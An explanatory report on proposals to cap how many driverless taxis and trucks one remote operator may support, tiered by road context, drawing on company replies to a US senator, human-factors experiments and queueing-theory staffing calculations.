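# Limits on how many driverless vehicles one remote operator may handle, set by road context

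## What remote operators do and what a ratio counts

Driverless taxis and trucks use an automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, to steer, brake and accelerate. The companies that run them also employ remote operators, who work in a control centre, sometimes on another continent, and support the vehicles over a network link when the software cannot resolve a situation, such as an odd road closure or a blocked pick-up bay. One remote operator usually serves many vehicles. Investors treat the number of vehicles per operator as a sign of the technology's progress, and some lawmakers have begun to treat it as something to regulate.

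One proposal would cap the number of vehicles per operator according to road context, with a lower cap around schools or in peak city traffic and a higher one on freeways. Contexts that share a cap form a tier. No government appears to have adopted such a rule. China has a flat ratio for all roads, and California considered one but dropped it.

Much of what the American public knows about these workers comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to the trucking company Aurora and to six developers of driverless cars and shuttles: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies replied, and his office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Interiano answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and the other six letters are in the same file.

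### Three roles

Job titles differ between companies and are a poor guide to the work. Zoox has "tacticians", Motional has "agents", and Tesla's "remote assistance operators" may do something the other companies forbid.

A remote monitor watches several vehicles continuously and decides when one of them needs help. Of the seven companies, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes closest to this. Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote in Zoox's reply that the centre monitors the robotaxis in the fleet, but that tacticians are not involved until the software sends a request. Their task therefore seems lighter than the one the definition describes.

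A remote assistant answers a vehicle's request with information or advice, and does not steer or brake. In Motional's reply, Samuel Wempe described a car that comes upon unfamiliar traffic controls near a pick-up point, stops, and sends the centre a view of the scene and a plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. The software then checks that path against current sensor data and follows it only if the way is clear.

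A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Tesla's policy director, Karen Steakley, wrote in the company's reply that its operators may do this only after every other intervention has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew or the police.

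In practice the roles overlap. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi service, wrote that it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, out of a travel lane and onto the shoulder of a fast road. At the time of Waymo's reply, nobody had used it outside training. At Tesla, the same person assists cars for most of a shift but drives one during a takeover. A rule therefore has to depend on what the operator is doing at the time, because someone driving one car remotely cannot attend to any other, whatever the centre's average number of cars per operator.

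Network delay also affects each role differently. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and noted that neither research nor any federal standard has identified a comparable threshold for remote assistance. Motional's link has a delay of about 300 milliseconds from car to operator, which would be alarming if the operator were driving but may be harmless if the operator is assisting a stopped car.

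What the vehicle does without these people determines how much safety depends on them. Engineers design each automated driving system for an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it should work. Tiers subdivide that domain. If a car passes a school at eight in the morning, its domain already includes that street and hour, and the only open question is how much human support it should have there. When the vehicle cannot continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop. According to Interiano, Aurora's trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request went unanswered. A Motional car that nobody can help remotely stays where it stopped, and the company may send staff to it.

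If a vehicle can always reach a safe stop unaided, having too few operators causes little worse than delays and blocked traffic. Markey's staff objected that the companies take this ability for granted. Waymo's creeping tool gives the objection some weight, since the company built it for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder rather than on it, with fast traffic approaching from behind.

### Four choices behind every figure

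A ratio such as "forty vehicles per operator" means little unless the person quoting it specifies which role the operators perform, whether it counts all operators employed or only those on duty, all vehicles owned or only those in service, and whether it is an average or the ratio at a given moment. Waymo's numbers show how much each of these choices affects the ratio.

Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. Waymo included both numbers in a letter to Markey but declined to give him the ratio, which it regards as confidential business information.

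Forty-three is an upper bound on the vehicles in service per operator, because some of the fleet is always charging, in a workshop or parked. Waymo gave no count of vehicles in service, but its mileage gives a rough estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles in an average hour. Assuming the cars average 20 mph, including stops at lights, about 1,190 are moving at any moment, or 17 per operator. At 15 mph, the figure is 23 per operator. Cars waiting for their next passenger are also in service, so the true average is between these estimates and 43. Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 for each hour that an operator is on duty, a ratio that doesn't depend on the number of vehicles in service.

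The number of vehicles per operator is lower if it counts everyone employed as an operator, not just those on duty. Aurora runs its centres round the clock on 12-hour shifts, and its specialists alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours a week, so staffing one seat for all 168 hours takes four people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If Waymo's rota were similar, 70 people on duty would mean 280 on the payroll, and the same fleet would have about 11 vehicles per operator. A count of operators on duty may also include people on breaks. At May Mobility, most operators work from 9:45 to 6:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, so each is away from the desk for about a sixth of the shift.

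Waymo's count of 70 people on duty also includes its event response team, whose members deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. A person busy with a collision is not answering routine questions from other cars. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the United States, including the whole event response team. In the extreme case where the team made up all of the American half, the other 35 people on duty would have 86 vehicles each. The ratio of 43 vehicles per person is therefore an upper bound for the workforce as a whole, but it may be too low for the people who answer ordinary requests.

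Whether a cap applies to an average or at every moment matters most for a rule about peak traffic. Suppose a service keeps 20 operators on duty all day, with 400 vehicles in service for half the day and 1,200 for the other half. The ratio is 20 vehicles per operator in the first half and 60 in the second, for an average of 40. A cap of 40 would allow this if it applied to the daily average, but not if it applied at every moment. Demand varies widely. WeRide (2026), a Chinese robotaxi company, told analysts that its cars in China make about 15 trips on an ordinary day and around 26 on peak days such as Valentine's Day.

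### What the companies report, and what they keep back

WeRide has reported the sharpest change in staffing. On the earnings call of 23 March 2026, its chief executive, Tony Han, said each remote operator assisted 40 vehicles, up from 10 in 2024. Its finance chief, Jennifer Li, said the figure of 40 was for the end of 2025. WeRide (2026), in the results release of the same day, listed the gain under its operations in China and credited an upgraded assistance system and a simulator that recreates rare road situations. By then, its commercial and test fleet in China had passed 800 robotaxis. If all of them count, 40 vehicles per operator implies about 20 operators. WeRide did not specify whether the ratio includes test vehicles, or whether it counts only operators on duty or everyone employed in the role.

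Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics trade paper, reported 3 vehicles per operator for WeRide in Saudi Arabia and 20 for Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company. Both figures are secondhand, drawn from the newsletter AV Market Strategist, whose author had followed the companies' earnings calls and had also calculated the figure of 43 for Waymo. Han and Li did not mention a Saudi figure in their prepared remarks.

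If the Saudi number is right, WeRide runs 3 vehicles per operator in Saudi Arabia and 40 in another country. The roads may not be the reason for the difference. WeRide began public rides in Riyadh only in October 2025, and a new site needs someone on duty even if it has only a handful of cars. Local permit conditions could also explain it.

Pony.ai has not publicly updated its figure of 20 vehicles per operator, though its fleet has grown. The fleet stood at 2,768 vehicles at the end of September 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, and the company was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. With every car on the road, the September fleet would need about 138 operators on duty at 20 vehicles per operator, and about 69 at WeRide's 40. That difference helps explain why Pony.ai's Wang Haojun, quoted by the brokerage site Longport, named the remote assistance ratio and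 the scale of operation as the keys to the business. Companies give these ratios to investors, for whom more vehicles per operator means a smaller wage bill. The ratios describe what companies do and don't measure how many vehicles an operator can safely handle.

To judge that, a regulator would need to know how often the vehicles need help. Markey asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and none of the seven companies gave it. Nicole DuPuis argued in May Mobility's reply that the industry has no standard measure, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests is irrelevant because its software resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. Tesla cited trade secrets. Motional came closest to answering. It reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now. Those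 percentages show that the mix of interactions has changed, but they don't give the total number.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, has a blunter explanation for why the figures stay private. According to Futurism, she said they would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". Her suspicion is hard to test without them. Waymo's point about raw requests is fair, but it is a reason to publish the number of requests that assistants answered and the time each took, rather than to withhold everything.

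Markey has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and says he is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His staff wrote that standards should vary with the level of autonomy a company has reached, with far more rigorous safeguards for vehicles with no safety driver aboard. A cap tiered by road would need a separate argument, because these standards would vary by vehicle.

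### The argument for tiered caps

The argument has five premises:

1. A remote operator can handle only a limited number of vehicles at once.
2. The need for help, and the harm that follows from late or wrong help, differ from one road context to another.
3. The company can know a vehicle's context early enough to act on it.
4. The company can move operators between contexts without adding risk through the move itself.
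5. A number of vehicles per operator serves better in a rule than a performance standard, such as a maximum time for answering a request.

Limited capacity would by itself justify a flat cap, and Zoox acts as though capacity is limited. It tracks its tacticians' workload in real time and, if necessary, calls in more tacticians, transfers sessions to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis.

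The case for tiered limits rests on the claim that road contexts differ. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, which suggests that the need for help varies along those lines, but it doesn't publish the figures, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. The places where vehicles need the most help may also not be the places where a mistake would do the most harm. An airport pick-up area might produce a stream of harmless questions, while a street outside a school might produce only a few, including the kind about a stopped school bus that a Waymo assistant in Austin got wrong. Limits would then be strictest at the airport if they were set by workload, and at the school if they were set by potential harm. The claim that contexts differ supports either approach and does not settle which to use.

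Knowing the context in time is simple when a school timetable supplies it and much harder when a water main bursts. Moving operators raises an odder difficulty, because under Waymo's arrangement there is hardly anyone to move. Its assistants work as a pool. Each takes a request that he or she has the certification to handle, typically spends seconds on it, and returns to the pool to wait for another vehicle's request. No assistant has a set of vehicles, so a cap of 10 in school zones cannot mean that one person looks after ten cars there. With pooled staffing the cap can only govern the total on duty. For each tier, the company divides the vehicles in service, V, by that tier's cap, C, and adds up the results:

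operators required = V₁/C₁ + V₂/C₂ + …

With hypothetical caps of 10 vehicles per operator near schools and 50 elsewhere, a company with 3,000 vehicles in service, 200 of them near schools, would need 20 operators for the school tier and 56 for the rest, or 76 in all. A true remote monitor, by contrast, has a set of vehicles, and the cap limits the size of that set. When one of those vehicles enters a stricter tier, the monitor must hand some of the others to a colleague, who has to take in their situation from scratch. That handover could itself add risk.

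The most doubtful part of the argument is its preference for a fixed ratio over a performance standard. WeRide went from 10 to 40 vehicles per operator in about a year. If a regulator had written the 2024 figure into law, the law would have required four times as many operators at the end of 2025 as WeRide was using. The regulator could not have told from the ratio alone whether the company had become more efficient or more careless. Waymo reports that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, and it expects its staffing to fall too. Regulators would not have to rewrite a limit on response time as this happened.

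An inspector, however, can count operators and cars on an ordinary evening without relying on a company's own definition of a request. The companies volunteered little about requests in their replies to Senator Markey, but a senator's letter cannot compel an answer. An agency that issues permits can require companies to report request data as a condition of the permit, and once it had that data, it would have much less reason to count operators and cars.

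## How many vehicles one person can watch

The argument for tiered caps starts from the premise that one remote operator can handle only so many vehicles. Hardly anyone disputes this, but there is disagreement about the number. Bogg and Birrell (2025) report in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* that about twenty years of research had produced estimates from two to 12. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) note in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that there are commercial plans for more than 30 vehicles per operator.

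Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell, transport researchers at Coventry University in England, attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that combined the jobs of remote monitor and remote assistant. Participants had to watch the vehicles and also fix any problems, so the result depended on how long the fixes took. A limit measured for one job may not hold for the other.

### The fan-out formula

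Robotics researchers worked on the question before robotaxis existed. They call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two times, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, later defined more exactly. Neglect time is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, a person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best. The formula is:

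vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While the first robot runs unattended, the operator can deal with others. Dividing the time a robot can be left alone (its neglect time) by the time each interaction takes gives the number of other robots the operator can handle, and adding 1 counts the first robot. In Crandall and colleagues' illustration, three interactions fit into the neglect time, so one person can manage four robots. With a fifth, the first robot would have to wait beyond its neglect time.

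If each car can run for nine minutes before it needs one minute of an operator's attention, the formula gives 9/1 + 1, or 10 vehicles per operator. Each car takes a tenth of the operator's time, so ten cars leave no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that threshold would limit the same operator to seven cars.

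The threshold used to define neglect time is a choice. If a company tolerates a car standing in a lane for two minutes rather than 20 seconds, neglect time is longer and one person can handle more cars. Fan-out therefore depends on the robots, the screens and the standard of service as well as on the operator. Fan-out can also be measured directly, as Olsen and Wood set out to do in *Fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich describe one method, which is to add robots until the work stops getting done any faster.

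Road context affects how many vehicles one person can manage by changing neglect time. In Olsen and Goodrich's example of a robot crossing a field of rocks and trees, the density of the obstacles affects how soon the robot gets stuck, but the size of the field doesn't. Crandall and colleagues expected clutter and routes with many branches to have the same effect as denser obstacles. This is the best theoretical support for tiers, since a crowded street should shorten neglect time and so reduce the number of vehicles one person can manage. But Olsen and Goodrich also pointed out that a slower robot can go unattended for longer, because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle. Cars near a school meet more obstacles per mile than cars on a freeway but cover fewer miles per minute, so the formula alone can't determine which of them need attention sooner.

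Under Crandall and colleagues' test for mixed groups, one person can manage a group only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose cars on a freeway have nine minutes of neglect time and a car on a school street has only three. Adding the school car to the group lowers the operator's limit from ten cars to four, because the operator can deal with only three others before returning to it. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because an operator could return to the school car several times while working through the rest. Even so, one vehicle in a demanding place can take up far more of an operator's capacity than its share of the fleet suggests.

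### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula describes an operator who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. Missy Cummings, the engineer who has criticised robotaxi companies for withholding their figures, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she and Paul Mitchell corrected for this. They added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

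A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The second cause is a loss of situation awareness, the researchers' term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In the example above, an average wait of two minutes raises the denominator from one minute to three and lowers the limit from ten cars to four.

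Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits in the formula lowered predicted capacity for the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software version. The 36 percent fall came with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Another version flagged upcoming busy periods, and people using it focused so much on adjusting the future schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble.

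Between sessions, the number of drones stayed at four while the number of surprises nearly doubled, and both the queues and the unnoticed waits grew significantly. This supports a tiered limit that depends on how eventful the surroundings are, but it doesn't show what the limits should be on roads. Only three people used each version of the software, supervising drones on bombing runs is very different from supervising taxis, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying their results to other fields.

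### The Coventry experiment

Bogg and Birrell's 2025 experiment is much closer to the work of a remote monitor. Twenty-four people watched simulated driverless cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry, a mid-sized city. Each person did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine cars. Their only job was to spot a car that had become stuck or whose software had disengaged, and hand it to a separate remote operator, who existed only in the scenario.

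Bogg and Birrell's later paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), describes the set-up. Each car was a video in its own section of a 50-inch screen, with a short text message giving the reason for any stop, a timer showing how long the car had stood still, and a coloured border showing the level of risk. The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, at lights or in queues. Roughly once every ten minutes, each car also had what the researchers called a "Call Dilemma", a longer stop meant to prompt the participant to step in. For example, the car might ask for help or stay put after the light had turned green. A dilemma came up about every 3 minutes 20 seconds with three cars, and about every 67 seconds with nine.

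*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that participants' situation awareness peaked when they watched five cars, and that they monitored best with five to seven. Temporary surges to nine didn't significantly reduce their performance. With three cars, some participants began to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for trouble and calling for handovers the cars didn't need.

The result for nine cars is less clear than this suggests. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both accounts may be true if average performance fell but results varied too much among the 24 participants for the fall to be statistically significant. The university concluded, more cautiously, that one person can safely monitor up to five cars. A regulator could use the experiment to defend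 a limit of five, seven or nine.

Nine was also the largest fleet tested, so if performance did hold up there, the researchers did not find the upper limit. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice in monitoring, and people who do it every day might manage more. But a 15-minute test is a poor guide to performance over the 12-hour shifts at Aurora's control centres. The experiment used the same suburb throughout and did not compare school zones, peak traffic and freeways, so it offers some support for capping the number of vehicles per person, but none for varying that cap with road context.

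The experiment's numbers don't apply to remote assistants, who only respond to requests for help. At the experiment's rate, WeRide's 40 vehicles per operator would produce four dilemmas a minute, and Coventry's participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond to one. Presumably WeRide's cars need help far less often, or its operators don't watch them in this way. A committee in California has still used the study in considering a fixed ratio of vehicles to operators.

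### Why people stepped in when they didn't need to

The 2026 paper looks more closely at the needless interventions. A car's border normally turned from green to amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds. In each trial, the researchers kept one car's border green during its last stop, even though the car stood still for much longer than that. The car needed help in half of these stops. People intervened more often when the alert was missing, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the cars in trouble.

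The researchers think that unresolved situations bother people, who would also rather act than wait, and that the amber border relieved this pressure by showing that the software had registered the stop. But participants had also learned that a green border meant a moving car, so a car that stood for nearly a minute with a green border may have looked faulty, and calling for help would have been sensible. The results fit both explanations. Either way, the alert had a drawback, because people who had it also stepped in less often when the car did need help.

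The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers accounted for 54 percent of needless interventions, followed by traffic lights (22 percent), congestion (17 percent) and pedestrians in the road (6 percent). These shares partly reflect how often each kind of stop occurred and how long it lasted. Participants complained that during a long passenger stop they couldn't tell whether anyone was getting in or out, and some asked for a camera inside the car or an updated message.

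The car's report mattered most. People helped 92 percent of the time when the car asked for help, and left it alone 94 percent of the time when it didn't. A limit of five or seven cars is therefore specific to this screen and these messages. A better or worse interface might raise or lower the limit, even with the same roads and people.

### Simultaneous requests and complex scenes

Remote assistants are also limited in how many requests they can answer at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested this limit in *Introducing ROADS* with 23 young adults who had no experience of remote assistance. Between one and four simulated cars approached motorway road works and requested a route at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. With more requests, participants missed more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their workload rating rose from 5.5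 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale.

How people gave instructions mattered almost as much. Workload averaged 6.1 when they picked from paths the software suggested and 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse. Motional's assistants use something like the easier method. An assistant who can handle four requests at once could also serve many more than four vehicles, because even a large fleet would rarely send four requests together if the cars seldom needed help.

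Watching many vehicles while also helping stuck ones is harder than doing either job alone. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* gave the stuck cars to someone else, and *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles, from an operator, who deals with one at a time. It cites an argument that one person can't build the awareness needed for both jobs. When the jobs are split, the number of vehicles per person depends on which staff a cap counts. If two monitors watch seven cars each and share one standby operator, the centre has seven cars per monitor but about 4.7 per staff member.

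Drone research gives a slightly higher figure for watching. In *FleetScape* (2026), expert pilots supervised a fleet on a three-dimensional map in a mixed-reality headset, and the researchers found a limit of around 10 drones. Beyond that, clutter and mental load reduced the pilots' awareness. The researchers proposed raising the limit by grouping the drones and planning more of the mission in advance, so this limit too depends partly on design.

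Only one of the recent experiments holds the number of vehicles constant and changes the surroundings. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people at Cranfield University monitored one vehicle at a time, either a car in dense traffic or a drone in crowded airspace. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car and from 14 positions, at three heights, around the drone. People reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, mainly because the situation demanded more of them and they understood it less well.

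The direction of that result fits the case for tiers, but a car and a drone differ much more than a freeway and a school street do. The study also measured awareness by participants' own ratings, which were higher with a vibrating vest and the screens off than with the screens alone. This raises some doubt about how well such ratings would reflect what a monitor knows about a real street. No experiment found so far has given the same people the same number of cars to watch on a school street, in rush-hour traffic and on a freeway.

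### A floor for the school-zone tier

Capping remote monitors at three vehicles each in school zones, to give children the closest attention, could lead to needless interventions, because some participants in the Coventry study started to intervene needlessly at that number. A needless handover had no consequences in the laboratory, but on a street it could delay a car that was about to move off and occupy the standby operator while another car might really be stuck. If the standby operator steers, the handover would also introduce remote driving, with its network delay, where the software had been coping. Passenger stops were the largest source of needless interventions in the Coventry study, and taxis make these stops outside schools at the start of the school day.

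A very strict cap can therefore cause errors too, and a school-zone tier may need a minimum number of vehicles per monitor as well as a maximum. But a minimum of five, taken from the Coventry experiment, could be too high for a busier street. At the experiment's rate, three cars produced 18 dilemmas an hour, five produced 30 and seven produced 42. If cars near a school met dilemmas twice as often, three of them would produce 36 an hour, within the range where people monitored best. Nobody has published the real rate. A minimum set in dilemmas per hour would allow for the difference, though it would be harder for an inspector to check than a count of cars.

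A company could also meet a minimum number of cars per monitor by mixing road contexts. A monitor might watch at least five cars, with no more than three near schools and the rest on quiet roads. By Crandall and colleagues' test, the added cars would have to be able to wait safely while the monitor attends to those near schools. Better messages about passengers getting in and out might prevent some of the needless interventions without a minimum, and they would be cheaper to try first.

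This evidence gives little support for setting a minimum number of cars for remote assistants. Coventry's finding about three cars concerns people who watch cars, whereas remote assistants have no set of cars to meddle with. Too little work could still harm assistants' performance, since Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency also reduce situation awareness.

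## How requests for help determine the number of operators

Remote assistants answer requests instead of watching cars, so safety depends on how long a vehicle waits for an answer. Call centres plan their staffing with queueing theory, which grew out of the same problem at telephone companies more than a century ago. Planners can use it to calculate the number of operators needed from the number of requests, the time each one takes and the longest acceptable wait.

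### Offered load and the chance of waiting

The calculation starts with the offered load, which is the average number of operators busy at once:

offered load = requests per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 100 vehicles in peak city traffic each request help twice an hour, and an operator spends 45 seconds on each request. Those 200 requests create 2.5 hours of work every hour. Three operators would have time for all of it, but requests arrive at uneven intervals, so about 70 percent of them would have to wait because all three operators were busy.

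That percentage comes from the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician who studied telephone traffic. With a for the offered load and c for the number of operators on duty, it has two steps:

T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

chance of waiting = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + T)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The terms in the second denominator are the relative likelihoods of different states of the control centre. The 1 is for no requests in hand, a is for one, a²/2! is for two, and so on. T covers every state in which all the operators are busy, whether or not a queue has formed. Dividing T by the whole denominator gives the share of the time that a new request would have to wait. The formula works only if c is greater than a. Otherwise requests arrive faster than the operators can clear them, and the queue keeps growing.

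A wait of a second or two is probably harmless, so a target would normally specify a time. The chance that a request waits longer than t is:

chance of waiting × e^(−(c − a) × t / h)

Here h is the average handling time, in the same units as t. The exponent contains the number of spare operators, c − a, so one extra operator can sharply reduce long waits.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take little time to handle while a few take much longer. It also assumes that operators answer requests in the order they arrive, that no request drops out of the queue, and that any operator can handle any request.

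### Three road contexts

The example below covers 100 vehicles in service in each of three road contexts. All request rates and handling times are assumptions, since the companies don't disclose theirs. The example also assumes a target of fewer than 1 percent of requests waiting more than 10 seconds.

On the freeway, each vehicle makes 0.2 requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The 100 vehicles make 20 requests an hour, for a load of 20 × 30 / 3,600, or 0.167. With two operators, T is 0.0152 and the chance of waiting is 0.0152 / (1 + 0.167 + 0.0152), or 1.3 percent. Multiplying that chance by e^(−1.833 × 10 / 30), which is 0.54, gives the share of requests that wait over 10 seconds, 0.7 percent. With one operator, 12.6 percent would wait that long.

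The same steps give the other rows:

| Context | Requests per vehicle per hour (assumed) | Handling time (assumed) | Offered load | Operators needed | Requests waiting over 10 seconds | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.2 | 30 seconds | 0.17 | 2 | 0.70% | 50 |
| Urban peak | 2 | 45 seconds | 2.5 | 7 | 0.57% | about 14 |
| School zone at opening time | 4 | 60 seconds | 6.67 | 13 | 0.75% | about 8 |
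| One pool for all 300 vehicles | 2.07 on average | 54 seconds on average | 9.33 | 16 | 0.98% | about 19 |

Any row with one fewer operator would miss the target. The assumed rates, if correct, would justify quite different caps for the three contexts. But the school zone gets the strictest cap only because the example assumes that vehicles there request help most often. Swapping the school zone and freeway rates would also swap their caps.

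The number of operators rises much more slowly than the load. The school zone has 40 times the freeway's load but needs only 6.5 times as many operators. The two freeway operators are idle more than 90 percent of the time, and the company needs the second one only because two requests occasionally overlap.

A fixed cap is a problem because larger fleets need fewer operators per vehicle. Under the same school-zone assumptions, a company with 10 vehicles would need four operators (2.5 vehicles each), one with 100 would need 13 (7.7 each), and one with 1,000 would need 80 (12.5 each). The roads, cars and speed of service would be the same in all three cases. A cap of 8 vehicles per operator would make the largest company hire 45 more operators than it needs to meet the target, while the smallest could comply with two operators and leave many of its cars waiting.

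A regulator could avoid this by publishing a table of caps by fleet size, or by limiting the wait instead.

### One pool or three teams

Separate teams for the three contexts would need 22 operators in total (2 + 7 + 13). One pool serving all 300 vehicles would need about 16, because an operator with no freeway requests could handle requests from the school zone.

The pool calculation uses an average handling time of 54 seconds for all requests. The result, 0.98 percent, is so close to the target that the actual mix of 30-, 45- and 60-second requests might require a 17th operator. Pooling also requires every operator to be able to handle every type of request, so Waymo's saving would be smaller if few of its assistants held every certification.

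Suppose a regulator derived tiered caps from the three separate teams and then applied them to a company that pools its operators. The company would have to keep 22 people on duty, six more than it needs to meet the target of no more than one request in 100 waiting over 10 seconds. With all 22 in one pool, about three requests in 100,000 would wait that long.

To protect children, the company could instead keep one pool of operators and have them answer school-zone requests first. By the same averaging shortcut, about 0.5 percent of those requests would wait over 10 seconds, compared with 0.75 percent with a dedicated team of 13. The centre would have 16 operators in total instead of 22, but requests from elsewhere would wait slightly longer.

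Pooling saves operators by reducing idle time, though, which leaves less spare capacity for unexpected requests. Operators in the pool are busy 58 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent across the three separate teams. If requests rose in city traffic alone, the separate urban team would run out of capacity at 2.8 times the usual rate and the pool at about 3.7 times, because the pool could draw on all the operators. If requests rose everywhere together, the pool would run out after a rise of only 71 percent, while the school team, the most heavily loaded of the three, could take a rise of 95 percent.

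### What the published models assume

The best-known estimate for a very large fleet comes from Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council. In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (2020), he used the Erlang C formula to estimate how many remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself.

Goodall had no data on requests for help, so he substituted disengagements, which are times when a car's software gives up control or a test driver takes over. California requires companies to report them, and Waymo's 2018 rate was one every 397 hours. Goodall assumed that each request would take five minutes and that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour. He calculated that this would require 19,072 operators, enough to cover a day shift, a night shift and everyone's days off.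 About 5,600 of them would be on duty at the daytime peak, or one for roughly every 4,500 vehicles.

That result depends almost entirely on the assumed request rate and handling time. The total falls to 4,074 people at one minute per request and rises to 37,538 at ten minutes. With one request per vehicle-hour at five minutes each, it would be 7.2 million. Goodall acknowledged that disengagements are a poor substitute for help requests, partly because test drivers start some of them and future cars may ask for help more readily.

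Waymo's staffing suggests the real rate is far higher. At one request every 397 hours, its 3,000 vehicles would make about eight requests an hour, and the company is unlikely to keep 70 people on duty for so few. If those 70 spent half their time on requests of 30 seconds each, they would answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. This is a guess, and some of the 70 have other duties, but it is much closer to the urban example above than to Goodall's rate.

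His finding about service targets is more robust. Making the target ten million times stricter, from a failure rate of 10⁻² per hour to 10⁻⁹, added only 6.3 percent to the number of operators, because random clumps of requests largely cancel out in a pool of thousands. They cancel out less in small teams. In the urban-peak example, lowering the share of long waits from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the team from seven operators to nine, an increase of 29 percent. Dividing operators into tiers creates smaller teams, so good service takes more operators, especially for small fleets.

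Goodall also tested an emergency by adding a million vehicles to the peak hour, as if people were fleeing an attack, while keeping requests per vehicle at the usual level. On the day shift, 16 percent of requests had to wait, for an average of less than a second. On the night shift, 57 percent waited, for an average of eight seconds. Those waits are short, but the extra vehicles increased night traffic by less than 6 percent, and without them only about one request in 11,000 would have waited. A large pool of operators staffed this closely to expected demand has little spare capacity for its size. The test did not cover the more worrying possibility that an emergency makes each vehicle request help more often.

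Some requests cannot wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models remote drivers who take control of a car while it merges onto a freeway. A car requests a remote driver when it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. If every remote driver is busy, the car merges without one. The model therefore uses a related formula, which gives the share of requests that go unanswered because every remote driver is busy. It pools requests from all the on-ramps and assumes that cars reach the ramps independently.

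Hickert and colleagues roughly estimated that one person could supervise every merge for 18 freeway vehicles. They assumed that each vehicle makes an 18-minute trip with one merge, which takes a minute of the supervisor's time. For driving on all roads, most of which involves no freeway merge, their text gives both 52 and 66 vehicles as the upper figure. The estimate of 18 holds only if merges follow one another without gaps or overlaps. If 100 of these freeway vehicles reach their merges at random times, an average of 5.6 need supervision at once. Keeping unsupervised merges below one in 1,000 would then take 15 people, each covering fewer than seven vehicles on average.

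In the worked example, the freeway could require a stricter cap than the school zone, even though the proposal would give the freeway the most lenient cap. The cap depends on the operator's job, and a merging car that needs the operator to drive it cannot wait 10 seconds.

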